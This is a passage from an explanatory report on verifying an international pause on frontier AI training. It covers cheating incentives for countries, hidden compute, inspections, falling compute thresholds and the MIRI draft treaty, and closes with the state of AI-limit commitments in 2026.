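Hardware guarantees such as kill switches could also lower T, the payoff from cheating. If T fell from 3.2 to 2.8, the critical window would shorten to 3.3 months. If it fell below 2.5, countries would comply without any monitoring.

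Verification also affects how much compute a cheater can use. Gan assumes that the follower can secretly run its whole programme, while Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. If the follower could hide only 1% of its compute, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed. By Gan's equations, at the start of the pause it would need about 25 months to catch up, and its window would not shrink to 6.89 months until about month 59. That is near the end of Plan A's five-year pause, but the hidden share would have to stay at 1% throughout.

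Scher and colleagues suggest that if countries dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries even more time to respond. They keep the chips in their draft so that people can continue to use current AI systems, accepting that countries would have less time to respond.

Governments may resist inspections for security reasons as well as financial ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, discusses the trade-off between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving that something is not happening. Inspectors who can confirm that a military data centre is not training a banned model may also learn what the centre is doing. Gan's η covers only the resources used for monitoring, so this security risk would be additional.

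### Why enforcement weakens as less compute suffices

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year, which is close to the middle rate in the previous section. The table applies this rate to the draft's limits, with chips assumed to run at half their top speed.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations that match a run of 10²⁴ at the start | Time needed on 16 H100s | Cluster limit that would give the same protection |
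|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Less than 1 chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | Less than 1 chip |

After about two and a half years, preventing the same capability would require inspectors to monitor individual chips. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is practical and consider morally undesirable.

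This would tighten both of Gan's bounds. Smaller projects are harder to find, so each finding costs more. A cheater also needs less time to gather enough chips for one. If the cost of a finding tripled every year, the pause in the main example would fail within five months instead of 18.9 months.

The MIRI draft bans research on training methods for this reason. The ban is necessary to the treaty but is one of its hardest parts to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed for training faster than the trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed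 by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of normal progress.

### Statements and commitments in 2026

No treaty limits training compute or AI capability. In July 2026, Finke described efforts towards one as still at a very early stage. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

Two statements about AI risk have drawn signatures from many people in the field, but neither obliges a signatory to stop anything. In 2023, leading figures from both countries supported one that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed another, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for it.

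At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Wanting everyone to slow down does not commit a company to slowing down alone, and in Gan's payoff table a company that did so would be worse off.

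Plan A has no official standing either. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a plan to slow the arrival of superintelligence so that the world is ready for it. Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development had already dismissed the fears behind the plan.

Governments could start working on verification before they agree on a limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that a US government body and the AI industry develop verification tools together and build a fully verifiable data centre. The MIRI draft would also begin with measures to build confidence and share information.

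Finke considers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest precedent for an AI limit. The treaty had detailed technical rules and elaborate checks on compliance. Russia suspended its participation in the latest successor, New START, after accusing the United States of breaking it, and New START has since expired.
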